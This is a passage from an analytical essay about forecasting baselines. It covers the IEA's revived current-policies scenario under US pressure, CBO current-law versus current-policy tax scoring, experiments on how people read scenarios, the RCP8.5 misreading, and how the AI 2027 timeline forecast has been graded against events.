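The new edition also lists a large change in US policy, from putting safety first to a "growth-first" approach with little regulation. The British scenarios exclude only the UK's own interventions, so they are supposed to explore changes in US policy. They left some room for this one, since four of the five 2023 scenarios scored only 1 or 2 out of 5 for global cooperation.

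### How AI 2027 has done so far

The AI Futures Project has checked its own scenario more closely. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, the team worked out a pace of progress for each numerical prediction. A pace of 1 means that events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. The overall figure was about 0.65. These are some of the individual results from that review, with one from August:

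| Prediction in AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 |
| Leading American company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
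| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

The overall figure depends a good deal on how the team combines the results. The mean across all 15 predictions is 0.75, and the median is 0.84. The team preferred to average by category, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result.

The choice of baseline matters even more. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team had published, which contained an error. The estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research scored very low. One of the scenario's authors explained on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had revised its view of the starting level.

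The team also judged most of its written predictions to be on pace. This judgment deserves less weight because the team was assessing its own work, and it admits that some of the predictions were already true when it published them.

They use the pace to adjust the scenario's dates. An event that the scenario places m months after its publication in April 2025 should arrive after m / pace months. In AI 2027, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, or between months 21 and 33. At a pace of 0.65, these become months 32 and 51, or late 2027 and mid-2029.

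In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimated pace to between 0.7 and 0.9 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used a new METR estimate to calculate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. On that measure, events were five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

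Within nine months, the assessment of AI progress against AI 2027's timeline went from well behind schedule to ahead of it, though on different measures. The scenario looks much more accurate now than it did in February, but the team's model of AI progress looks less accurate because it was too cautious about what the scenario had emphasised.

The miss on China differs because it concerns what a government would do. A forecaster who assumed no change in Chinese policy would have done better on that point. The team also took a long time to settle which policies its forecasts assumed. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns unrelated to technology, while some authors assumed there would be none. Since August, its forecasts have been conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. If governments had restricted AI development before then, it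 would have been unclear whether the resulting delay counted as a forecasting error.

### What a short horizon does to a frozen baseline

Governments will almost certainly change their energy laws over 25 years, so nobody expects the world of 2050 to match a current-policies scenario. Over three to five years, a scenario that assumes no policy change has a fair chance of being close to what happens, at least where law changes slowly. The European Union's AI Act, for example, took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force.

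Executive decisions are less durable. In October 2023, President Biden signed an order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. A current-policies scenario with a cut-off date that November would have included this requirement, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The larger difficulty is that AI can change a great deal while the laws stay the same. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubled every three months, it would grow about 4,000-fold in three years. Such a trend may not continue, but even a much slower one would leave a law covering systems that its drafters never had in mind. Suppose a country requires developers to test chatbots for harmful answers. By 2029, most AI systems may be agents that run businesses and rarely answer questions. The forecaster then has to guess whether the regulator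 will apply the unchanged rule to agents.

Delays also matter more when the horizon is short. One year between editions is 4% of a 25-year horizon but 20% of a five-year one. The first British set drew on evidence from 2023 and came out in April 2025, when about a quarter of the period up to 2030 had passed.

AI forecasters can often check their predictions sooner than energy forecasters can. The AI Futures Project graded its first predictions ten months after publishing them, whereas the IEA's 2022 projection for solar installations in 2040 is still 14 years from its target date. An AI forecaster who records the cut-off date, the laws counted and the assumed rate of progress can learn within a year or two which of them proved wrong.

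## Why do governments fight over the baseline?

Governments have fought over which laws a scenario should count. In July 2025, US energy secretary Chris Wright threatened to withdraw the United States from the IEA unless the agency changed how it worked. Republicans in Congress had been pressing the agency to bring back its current-policies scenario. That summer, the US Senate measured a tax bill against a new baseline, which changed the bill's estimated effect from a cost of $3.3 trillion to a saving of $0.5 trillion.

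### How the IEA's lead scenario changed

For years the *World Energy Outlook* led with a Reference Scenario that counted only existing policy. The 2000 edition left out "possible, potential or even likely" new policies, although the IEA wrote that governments would inevitably adopt some. The quotation comes from the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Restoring the International Energy Agency’s Energy Security Mission* (2024), a critical report by the committee's Republican staff. The IEA has since changed its main scenarios five times:

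| Edition | What the IEA did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Renamed the Reference Scenario "Current Policies" and put a New Policies Scenario in the lead | To take account of plans that governments had announced but not yet carried out |
| 2019 | Renamed New Policies "Stated Policies" | To stress that it counts only policies already announced |
| 2020 | Dropped current policies | Such a path was "difficult to imagine" in the circumstances of the pandemic |
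| 2021 | Made net zero a full scenario and added announced pledges | The hosts of that year's UN climate summit had asked what the 1.5°C goal would require; the pledges scenario showed how far promises would go towards it |
| 2025 | Brought back current policies and left out announced pledges | The pandemic and the energy crisis had passed; many countries had not updated their pledges |

In 2020 the IEA dropped the stricter of its two older exploratory scenarios, so readers could no longer compare the other one with it. The committee's staff write that the IEA discontinued both that year and replaced them with stated policies. But the IEA had only renamed the New Policies Scenario, in 2019, and a scenario of that type had led the *Outlook* since 2010.

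The IEA has given three explanations for dropping its current-policies scenario. In 2020, as Evans reports, it said that the current-policies path was hard to imagine. By 2024 it argued that the scenario had not been "policy-neutral", because it ignored actions that governments had announced. In 2025 it wrote that it had dropped the scenario amid turmoil in energy markets and rapid policy changes. These explanations are compatible, but only the last describes a temporary problem, so the 2024 objection, if it was right, still applied in 2025.

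Birol has given several reasons for the return as well. At the launch he said governments' policies now "diverge substantially" and policymakers needed a framework, according to New Energy World. Bloomberg's *US Renews Threat to Withdraw From IEA Over Climate Advocacy* (2026) reports that he attributed the decision to rising political and economic uncertainty and denied that US pressure caused it. In February 2026 he said the decision came from the agency's examination of data, according to Schonhardt's *Europe defies Trump team over IEA climate fight* (2026).

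So unsettled policy was a reason both to drop the scenario in 2020 and to restore it in 2025. Both decisions can be defended. In 2020 laws were changing so fast that a scenario based on existing ones would soon have been out of date. In 2025 governments were moving in opposite directions, so a wider range of scenarios was useful. But while the IEA has published a rule for when a law enters a scenario, it has never published one for when a scenario enters or leaves the set, which makes it hard to answer people who suspect the decisions were political.

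### The pressure from Washington

The dispute grew partly out of the Biden administration's decision in early 2024 to pause new permits for exports of liquefied natural gas. David Turk, the deputy energy secretary and a former deputy head of the IEA, defended the pause in the Senate by citing the 2023 *Outlook*, in which world gas demand peaked before 2030. His own department's statistics office, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), projected that demand would grow until 2050.

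In March 2024 two senior Republicans, Senator John Barrasso and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, wrote to Birol that the IEA had become a "cheerleader" for the energy transition. That December, Barrasso's staff on the Senate committee called for a "business as usual" reference case like the EIA's.

The pressure increased after President Trump took office. "We will reform the way the IEA operates or we will withdraw," Wright said in July 2025, according to AFP. Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee added a provision ending US funding for the agency to a spending bill and wrote that it had "abandoned objectivity", according to IENE's *House Republicans Move to Pull Funding for International Energy Agency*. In August, *Trump team pushes for ouster of top IEA official* (Dabbs and Schonhardt, 2025) reported that the administration wanted to replace Mary Warlick, the IEA's American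 second-in-command. US officials had also urged the agency in meetings to stop publishing data that they thought promoted clean power. By then the IEA had promised to bring back the current-policies scenario.

Sources disagree about how much of the IEA's money comes from the United States. The best-documented figures come from the committee's staff, who report that since 2021 the country has paid on average 14% of the total budget, which includes voluntary contributions, and 23% of the regular budget, which is funded by members' dues. *Trump officials want to force IEA to withdraw support* (Velyka) reports that the IEA also puts the American share at 14%, averaged over ten years. The Institute for Energy Research, an American group that favours fossil fuels, and *Energy Sec. Chris Wright Has His Way With The IEA* (Blackmon, 2025) both give 18% without naming a source.

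The 18% may come from dividing Bloomberg's figure for the US payment, roughly $6 million a year, by the committee staff's figure for the regular budget, about $33.2 million. For the US share of all IEA spending, 14% is the right figure.

Six million dollars is a small sum for more than 30 governments to replace, and the United States wasn't paying it reliably. In February 2026 it was two years behind (Mathiesen and Munster, 2026, *US two years behind on payments to energy club*). The threat to leave probably mattered more than the threat to stop paying, because the United States had helped to found the agency.

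Birol says the pressure did not bring the scenario back, Wright gives him credit for the change, and Evans writes that the scenario returned after heavy American pressure. The pressure probably affected at least the date. The pandemic and the worst of the energy crisis were over well before 2025, yet in 2024 the IEA was still defending its decision to do without the scenario, and it changed course within months of a threat from a founding member. Nobody outside the agency can know whether it would have restored the scenario later without the pressure.

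The critics didn't get everything they wanted. The IEA refused to call the scenario it brought back "business as usual", and it kept both the net-zero scenario and a stated-policies scenario in which oil demand peaks around 2030.

The 2025 edition changed the order of the scenarios, putting current policies first, in chapter three, and stated policies next, in chapter four. The data tables at the back use the same order. Carbon Brief counted how often each scenario's name appears per 100 pages. Stated policies appeared most often, followed closely by current policies, while mentions of the net-zero scenario had declined. This is a crude measure of emphasis, because some mentions may be warnings against misreading the scenario.

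### The fight moves to net zero

In February 2026, on the sidelines of a meeting of energy ministers at the IEA's Paris headquarters, Wright told a panel that the reforms were unfinished. "We don't need a net zero scenario," he said (Euronews, 2026). He gave the agency about a year to drop its support for net zero, according to *US to West's energy watchdog*, an article on the industry site Oil & Gas 360.

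European governments resisted. *A quiet climate retreat at IEA* (Storrow and Schonhardt, 2026) reported that the meeting ended without its customary joint declaration. Austria's energy secretary, Elisabeth Zehetner, said Europe would not be "blackmailed". Jonathan Elkind, who worked on international energy policy in the Obama administration, told Schonhardt that the vast majority of members would reject the idea that climate is none of the IEA's business.

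European leaders also have political hopes for the agency. In 2024 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, praised it as "our armed wing for implementing the Paris Agreement". That praise is awkward for an organisation that wants to be seen as a neutral source of data, and Barrasso's staff quoted it to support their case.

After the ministers' meeting, Birol said the IEA had not decided whether to keep the net-zero scenario, according to Industrial Info Resources' *US threatens to leave International Energy Agency over climate-focused forecasts*. The November 2026 edition still included the scenario, but the press release did not mention it, as Blackmon (2026) notes with approval in *The Real News In IEA’s 2026 Global Outlook*. An agency under pressure from both sides can keep a scenario in its report but publicize it less.

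### The case for a strict baseline

The best argument for bringing back the current policies scenario is that analysts measure a policy's effect by subtracting the baseline from the outcome with the policy. If the baseline already includes the policy, the measured effect is zero. Barrasso's staff make this point about costs as well as benefits. A government can't learn what its climate plans will cost from a baseline that assumes it has already carried them out.

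Their example is the Clean Power Plan, a 2015 rule to limit emissions from American power stations. They cite an analysis by the Global Energy Institute, part of the US Chamber of Commerce, which found that the Environmental Protection Agency had moved expensive changes into its base case, so they no longer counted as costs of the rule. The institute opposed the rule, so its account may be unfair to the agency, but anyone who sets a baseline could use the trick it describes.

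Supporters also say that investors need a cautious base case because governments can easily withdraw plans they have only stated. The Institute for Energy Research points to recent climate policy rollbacks in New York and California. Neil Atkinson, who once ran the IEA's oil market division, and Adam Sieminski, who headed the EIA under President Obama, worry about shortages. In *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*, they calculate that the world will need an extra $750 billion of oil and gas exploration over ten years if demand follows the current-policies scenario. Under stated policies, spending at today's level would still fall $300 billion short.

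In the current-policies scenario, oil demand is still rising in 2050. Whether that is a cautious assumption depends on what the reader stands to lose. The main risk for a country that imports its oil is expecting too little demand and running into a shortage, so planning for high demand is prudent. But a bank that lends for an oil field with a 30-year life loses money if demand falls, so for the bank this scenario is optimistic.

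Some supporters also attribute the IEA's forecast of peak oil before 2030 to the wrong scenario. The forecast came from the stated-policies scenario, which counts only the plans that pass the agency's credibility check. The Institute for Energy Research and Blackmon both write that it came from the announced-pledges scenario, which they say replaced current policies. Another critic claimed that the IEA's core scenario assumed full delivery of the Paris pledges, which the agency's spokesman called "entirely false", according to Waldman (2025), in *Republicans want IEA to stop predicting ‘peak oil’*. The error weakens the charge that the old outlook rested on wishful promises, but it doesn't affect the argument about measurement.

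Sieminski supported some of the reforms but warned Waldman that using money to make the IEA discard its clean energy analysis could badly damage the agency's reputation. If governments can use money to influence which scenarios the IEA publishes, readers have less reason to trust any of its scenarios, including the one Sieminski wanted back.

### The case against it

Opponents object to what governments would have to do for the scenario to come true. According to Evans, Japan and South Korea would have to fail to carry out their latest electricity plans, China would have to abandon its provincial targets for clean power, and European countries would have to miss their deadlines for closing coal plants. Brazil, Turkey and India would also have to not set up the carbon markets they have planned. Any one of these failures is quite possible, but the scenario requires all of them.

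Barrasso's staff reply that the scenario only counted the policies in effect at the time and never assumed that announced policies would fail. That fairly describes the intention, but the distinction doesn't change the numbers. The model has to produce a figure for the coal that Japan burns in 2035, and the figure is the same whether the modellers leave the electricity plan out or expect it to fail.

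Oil Change International, which campaigns against fossil fuels, calls the revived current-policies scenario "obsolete" in *WEO shows oil and coal still set to peak* (2025) and suggests renaming it the "Crude Pipedream Scenario". It refers to the stated-policies scenario throughout as "business as usual", the name that Barrasso's staff give to current policies.

Much of the dispute is over which scenario gets called "business as usual", because anyone who expects something different then has to explain why. Oil demand keeps growing in the current policies scenario, so if that is the baseline, campaigners have to show that demand will fall. In the stated policies scenario, demand peaks around 2030, and an oil company has to explain why it is still looking for new fields.

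The IEA hasn't been consistent about this either. In 2020 it warned readers not to take stated policies as a baseline, because governments might not carry them out. In 2024 Laura Cozzi, one of its directors, said "STEPS for us is the baseline", referring to the Stated Policies Scenario. The 2020 warning was the better advice, and it applies to current policies too.

### The same argument about taxes

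American budget law has a similar problem, and its baseline has legal force. In 2017 Congress cut income taxes but set most of the cuts for individuals to expire at the end of 2025. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that estimates what bills cost, normally compares a bill with a "current law" baseline, in which temporary tax cuts end on schedule. Extending the cuts is expensive by that measure. Senate Republicans preferred a "current policy" baseline, in which the cuts continue past their legal end date, so extending them adds no cost.

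(The names are confusing for anyone who comes from energy. The IEA's current-policies scenario kept most expiring measures going in 2025, so on this point it resembles the budget's current-policy baseline.)

In June 2025 the CBO published estimates of the Senate's version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act under both rules:

| Baseline | What happens to the 2017 tax cuts without the bill | Effect of the bill on deficits, 2025–2034 |
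|---|---|---|
| Current law | Most of the individual cuts expire after 2025 | $3.3 trillion higher |
| Current policy | They continue | $0.5 trillion lower |

The bill is the same in both rows. It sets the same tax rates and leaves the government with the same debt. The official cost is

cost = deficits with the bill − deficits in the baseline

and only the second term has changed. The two baselines must therefore differ by 3.3 − (−0.5) = $3.8 trillion, which is roughly what it costs to continue the expiring tax cuts for the decade.

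The Republican choice has some merit. People were already paying the lower rates, and most would have experienced the expiry as a tax rise. The CBO's usual rules also treat taxes and spending differently. The agency assumes that temporary tax cuts will end on schedule but that large benefit programmes such as food assistance will continue after their authorisation runs out.

Measuring against current policy can leave most of a tax cut's cost out of the official estimates. Suppose Congress passes a tax cut worth $100 billion a year for one year, then extends it for another nine. Measured against current law, the first bill costs $100 billion and the second $900 billion. But the second bill costs nothing if it is measured against current policy, so the official estimates total $100 billion even though the government has given up $1 trillion in revenue.

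Barrasso's staff had made the same complaint about the IEA and the Environmental Protection Agency six months earlier, that putting a policy in the baseline hides its cost. Barrasso, by then the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, voted for the tax bill. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because the tax cuts were in effect in 2025 and many of the IEA's stated policies were not. Still, in each case he supported the baseline that suited the policy he wanted.

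Democrats have done the same. When Congress made most of President Bush's tax cuts permanent in January 2013, the CBO put the cost at nearly $4 trillion over ten years relative to current law. The Obama White House measured the deal against a baseline in which all the cuts continued, and presented it as deficit reduction.

### What the fighting is evidence of

Officials in both fields act as if the baseline matters. American officials pressed the IEA over its scenarios for more than a year, and European ministers defended them. This is good evidence that officials expect other people to respond to the numbers, but they could be wrong. They may also have other motives, since a fight with an international agency over climate can please voters and donors at home even if no investor changes a plan because of it.

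The scenario may not have changed the decision on gas permits. Turk cited the *Outlook* to defend a pause that the administration had already announced, and an administration that wanted to slow gas exports could have found other grounds. Barrasso's staff clearly believe that the permits would have gone ahead if the IEA had still been publishing a current policies scenario in 2023, but they don't demonstrate it.

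Senate Republicans passed the tax bill through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass a budget bill as long as it doesn't add to deficits beyond the years it covers, usually ten. A permanent extension of the tax cuts would have broken that rule if measured against current law, under which the cuts were due to expire. Republicans instead measured it against current policy, under which extending the cuts added nothing to deficits, and the Senate made them permanent.

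Even in this case, Republicans had promised to extend the tax cuts before they chose the baseline that let them do it. With the usual baseline, they would probably have given the cuts another end date, as they did in 2017. So the baseline probably determined how long the tax cuts last, because a rule gives it legal force. No such rule applies to the IEA's scenarios, which can influence a decision only if somebody reads them and is persuaded.

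## Do readers take one scenario for the prediction, and would probabilities help?

Readers who get three scenarios without probabilities still have to plan for something. Scenario planners have long believed that most readers settle on the middle one, though researchers have hardly tested this. If they do, it becomes the central path, the scenario that readers treat as the expected future whether or not its authors do. In the IEA's latest set, that would be the stated policies scenario, which lies between current policies and net zero. In the best-known cases of misreading, however, people settled on a scenario at the edge of the set.

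### Where the claim comes from

Pierre Wack, an economist, led scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s and described the method in two articles in 1985. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a summary of both articles, includes his warning that managers shown three scenarios along a single dimension, such as a low, a medium and a high oil price, are tempted to pick the middle one as the most likely. If they are shown one optimistic and one pessimistic scenario, they are tempted to split the difference. This is an observation from Wack's trial and error with Shell's managers, not an experimental result.

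Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, advised planners to write no more than four scenarios and ideally three. Two should describe different worlds, and the third should be "surprise-free", following what managers already believe. He wrote that the surprise-free scenario rarely comes true but should be included because managers who see only unfamiliar futures will probably reject the whole exercise. It also let him show them how fragile their assumptions were. A current-policies scenario is similar, since it starts from laws that readers know. But Wack could explain to Shell's managers in person why the familiar future might not last. Most readers of a published report don't have someone to explain this to them, and may keep relying on the familiar scenario.

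Psychologists have found that an option becomes more attractive to shoppers when it lies between two others, which they call the compromise effect. In a study Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky reported in 1992, people divided evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. When the researchers added an expensive third camera, 57% chose the mid-priced one, and the rest split about evenly between the other two. This only weakly supports Wack's claim, because choosing what to buy is different from judging what will happen. The middle camera offers some of the quality and some of the saving, but a future doesn't become more likely because modellers have described a worse one and a better one.

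Picking the middle scenario can still be sensible if modellers choose the outer ones as the limits of what could happen, because the outcome then probably lies between them. The IEA's outer scenarios aren't such limits, since its net-zero scenario is a goal and governments could fall short of its current-policies scenario by repealing laws.

### What the experiments found

Companies adopted scenario planning long before anyone tested it. By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies reported using it, according to Phadnis (2017). Phadnis searched the literature and found only three experiments on whether it influences managers' judgement. All three used students, and the two that measured confidence reached opposite conclusions.

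Paul Schoemaker found in 1993 that scenarios led people to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which suggests they had become less sure of themselves. *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996) reports an experiment in which 186 people read zero, one or two scenarios about how a quantity might change, then forecast it over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

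The two results may be compatible. Kuhn and Sniezek measured confidence separately from uncertainty, and the number and type of scenarios did affect uncertainty. Someone can give a wider range and also feel surer of it. A minister who has read all the IEA's scenarios might accept that oil demand could rise or fall, and still feel that she now understands the oil market.

A more detailed experiment tested whether scenarios improve forecasts. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, gave 68 business students 20 weeks of sales figures for each of six phones and tablets and asked them to forecast the next week. The researchers had generated the figures at random around a constant level of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. Some students also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product:

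| What the students saw | Students | Average error (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Sales figures only | 23 | 16.9 |
| Sales figures and two mildly worded scenarios | 23 | 24.3 |
| Sales figures and two strongly worded scenarios | 22 | 23.4 |

The scenarios made the errors about 40% larger. A commercial forecasting program, working from the sales figures alone, had an average error of 10.7. The students also had to decide how many units of each product to make, and those with scenarios made worse decisions because their forecasts were worse. The scenarios didn't cure overconfidence. Students in all groups together made 408 estimates of how much sales varied, and only six were too high. Yet those who had scenarios rated their usefulness at more than 4 out of 5.

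Goodwin and colleagues attributed the worse forecasts to the weight students gave the latest week's sales. People who extend a graph by eye tend to give the last point too much weight. For the products with steadier sales, each unit of last-week sales above the average raised forecasts by about 1.1 units among students without scenarios and about 1.5 units among those with them. The students with scenarios seem to have believed whichever one matched the latest movement and discounted the other. If policymakers read scenarios the same way, the one they treat as the central path will depend on recent news. They might favor the high-demand scenario after an oil shortage, or the fast-progress scenario just after an impressive AI model comes out.

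That experiment had no middle scenario, because the researchers wanted to draw attention to the extremes. In the study closest to Wack's claim, from 1987, Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol gave people optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios along with past sales. Goodwin and colleagues report that the scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate. They hypothesize that a middle scenario may draw unwarranted attention away from the extremes.

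There is some evidence against Wack's other claim, that people given two scenarios assume the outcome will fall midway between them. Goodwin and four colleagues asked people to forecast what a scenario implied, and showed some of them an opposite scenario as well. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, they report that people judging a best case were more optimistic if they had also read a worst case, and people judging a worst case were more pessimistic if they had also read a best case. Those who had read both were also more confident. This isn't a direct test of Wack's claim, since the participants were working out the consequences of one scenario, not predicting what would happen. But it suggests that a reader who sees current policies next to net zero may imagine both as more extreme than the modellers intended, at least where the report gives no figures.

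Policymakers often see scenarios beside a model's central projection. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, Önkal, Sayim and Gönül (2013) gave people a model's forecast with a best case, a worst case, both or neither. People who received scenarios changed the model's forecast less, according to Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin (2020) in *Judgmental adjustments and scenario use*. *Supporting Judgment in Predictive Analytics*, a later review that includes its own experiment, also found that scenarios can make people more willing to accept a model's single number and can lead them to underestimate the uncertainty around it. This looks like anchoring, in which a number that people see first, or that someone makes prominent, influences their later judgements. Adding scenarios may therefore increase readers' reliance on the central forecast, even when the publisher wants to reduce it.

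A scenario's wording can also affect readers' forecasts. In the 2020 study, 118 people each saw the model's forecast with one scenario, either optimistic or pessimistic. Both the outlook and the strength of the language affected their own forecasts. The strength of the language had made no significant difference to the students who read two opposing scenarios, so it may have more influence when a scenario appears alone, as it often does in a news story.

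*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) reports more encouraging results. Participants recommended a way of managing a fishery, using a computer tool that presented the uncertainty as either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but those with scenarios more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of conditions, mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases. Scenarios may be more useful for choosing a strategy, as participants did here, than for naming a number, as Goodwin's students had to do, which is roughly what Wack would have expected.

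### What negotiators did with a range

Only one of the experiments tested policymakers, and it used a range of projections instead of scenarios. In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues questioned 217 policymakers at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris. More than half were active negotiators, and eight led their countries' delegations. For comparison, they put the same questions to 140 European business students who had trained for a simulated climate negotiation.

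Each participant first gave the chances that warming by 2100 would be below 2°C, 2 to 3°C, 3 to 4°C or above 4°C. The researchers then showed them climate models' projections for one emissions path, based on countries' pledges, and asked for the chances again, assuming emissions followed that path. Unless someone had private knowledge of the models, the rational answer was to repeat the models' figures. Only 19% of policymakers came close to doing so, compared with 25% of students. Most policymakers moved towards the models' figures, but on average they stayed nearer to their first answers than to those figures. Negotiators moved less than other policymakers.

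The first answers show that the policymakers distinguished a target from a prediction. At a conference that agreed to keep warming "well below 2°C", the median policymaker gave that outcome an 8% chance. So a target scenario probably won't mislead this audience about how much warming to expect.

The researchers suggest several reasons why policymakers held to their first answers. The policymakers were more confident than the students. Negotiators may have avoided figures that conflicted with their country's position. People may also have answered an easier question than the one they were asked. When asked how much the world would warm if emissions followed a given path, they may have mixed in their doubts about whether emissions would follow it. That would be a serious problem for any scenario set with policy baselines, because such a set exists to separate P(outcome | policy) from P(outcome),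 and the reader would be turning the first back into the second.

Some people saw a chart with only the average and the range that held 90% of the models' projections, while others also saw a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw the dots generally gave answers closer to the models' projections, but the dots made no significant difference to the students. This is a reason for caution about all the other experiments, since a result from business students may not hold for policymakers.

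### How a worst case became "business as usual"

One consequential misreading in climate research involved RCP8.5, the highest scenario in its set. RCP8.5 is a path of greenhouse gas emissions that researchers published in 2011 for climate modellers to use as a common input. In it, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that its makers chose it from the high end, around the 90th percentile, of the baseline scenarios then available, which assume no additional effort to limit climate change. Other baselines had much lower emissions and were equally plausible.

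Many people nevertheless presented RCP8.5 as the most likely "business as usual" future. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who write such scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. The scenario did assume no new climate policy, so the label seemed to fit. A climate scientist who needed one future without climate policy could use RCP8.5 without learning that it came from the top of a wide range.

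The percentile ranks RCP8.5 among the scenarios that modellers had published. It doesn't mean there was a 10% chance that emissions would be at least as high. If modellers had published more coal-heavy scenarios, RCP8.5 would have had a lower percentile without becoming any more likely.

Climate modellers have now replaced the old set of scenarios with seven new ones. These are for the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP7), in which modelling groups around the world run the same experiments. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out the design in April in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They judge that the old set's highest level of emissions has become implausible, because renewables are cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly. According to Utrecht University's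 *New global emission scenarios*, emissions in recent years have largely followed the old set's middle-of-the-road scenario, so in this case a reader who took the middle scenario for the prediction would have been roughly right.

Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, used a simple climate model to estimate the warming in each of the new scenarios:

| Scenario | What it assumes | Warming by 2100 |
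|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back current policies | 3.3°C |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C |
| High-to-low | High until mid-century, then net-zero carbon dioxide by 2100 | 2.8°C |
| Medium-low | Medium until 2040, then net-zero carbon dioxide by 2100 | 2.3°C |
| Low | Governments aim to keep warming likely below 2°C | 1.8°C |
| Low-to-negative | Warming overshoots 1.5°C, then emissions fall far below zero | 1.7°C |
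| Very low | Warming overshoots 1.5°C as little as plausible | 1.6°C |

The old set's top scenario, a successor to RCP8.5, reaches 4.7°C in the same model. Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of the gap between that and today's current-policies path to real progress. The rest exists because the old scenario was never a likely baseline. In May 2026, President Trump posted that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He mistook a worst case for a prediction, as did the people who had called RCP8.5 business as usual.

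The new set has no baselines that leave out climate policy. Its scenarios start from current policies and show what could happen if governments keep, strengthen or weaken them, which is closer to the IEA's method. But the scenario names may cause a new misunderstanding. The one built on the familiar assumption that today's policies stay frozen is called Medium, which suggests that it is the central case. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn against treating it as the most likely scenario, but readers who see only a chart will miss that warning.

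### Peak oil and the year 2027

The response to the IEA's 2025 edition was similar. The current-policies scenario, which the IEA had brought back after the political fight over its baseline, had the highest oil demand in the set. The headline on Bousso's column referred to the IEA's "bullish oil outlook", treating that one scenario as the agency's outlook. The Irish Times' headline said oil and gas demand would rise for 25 years "without global change". That phrase keeps the scenario's condition, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean "unless something unexpected happens".

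Wack's theory that readers take the middle scenario for the forecast fits the IEA's 2024 and 2025 editions badly. In 2024, announced pledges were between stated policies and net zero, yet critics attacked the IEA for predicting that oil demand would peak before 2030, which was a result from stated policies. In 2025, stated policies were in the middle, between current policies and net zero, but current policies made the headlines. In both years, people treated the scenario with the highest demand as the forecast. The IEA led its 2024 report with that scenario, and the 2025 scenario was new, listed first and politically charged.

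With AI 2027, the misreading came from the title. Many readers understood that its authors expected superintelligence in 2027. The authors later added a note to clarify that 2027 had been their most likely single year when they published the scenario, and that their medians were somewhat later. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event has an even chance of having happened. An invented distribution shows how far apart the two can be:

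| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 | 10% | 62% |
| Later or never | 38% | – |

A forecaster could think that 2027 is the most likely year for superintelligence to arrive, while her median is 2029 and she gives a 75% chance that it arrives after 2027 or never. She could honestly write a story set in 2027, because no other year is as likely. But someone who reads only the title would think she expects superintelligence in 2027, when she thinks it will probably come later or never. In forecasts of when a technology will arrive, the most likely year often comes before the median, because the technology can't arrive before today but could be delayed for decades.

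These cases suggest that a name, a title or the order of presentation can matter more than a scenario's position in the set. They don't refute Wack, because people noticed these misreadings for being conspicuous. Thousands of planners could take the middle scenario each year without anyone writing about it.

### The dispute over probabilities

An obvious remedy is for modellers to state how likely each scenario is. Climate researchers have argued about whether to do this for at least 25 years. In 2000 the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 emissions scenarios without probabilities. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* the following year. He argued that policymakers need to know how likely a danger is when they weigh it, and that if experts won't estimate this, readers will make their own, less informed estimates.

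Two of the scenario authors, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, replied that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated experiments and measured frequencies. Nobody can repeat the twenty-first century to count how often governments tax carbon. They feared that experts would present opinions as probabilities, hiding the uncertainty that the scenarios were meant to show.

The first part of their reply would also rule out probabilities for elections and wars, which happen only once too, yet people make useful estimates for both. Their fear about false precision is better founded. Five of the people who wrote AI 2040 estimated the chance of its Plan A, and their answers ranged from 3% to 15%, although they had spent months working on the same scenario. A reader who saw only the average wouldn't know that the estimates differed by as much as a factor of five.

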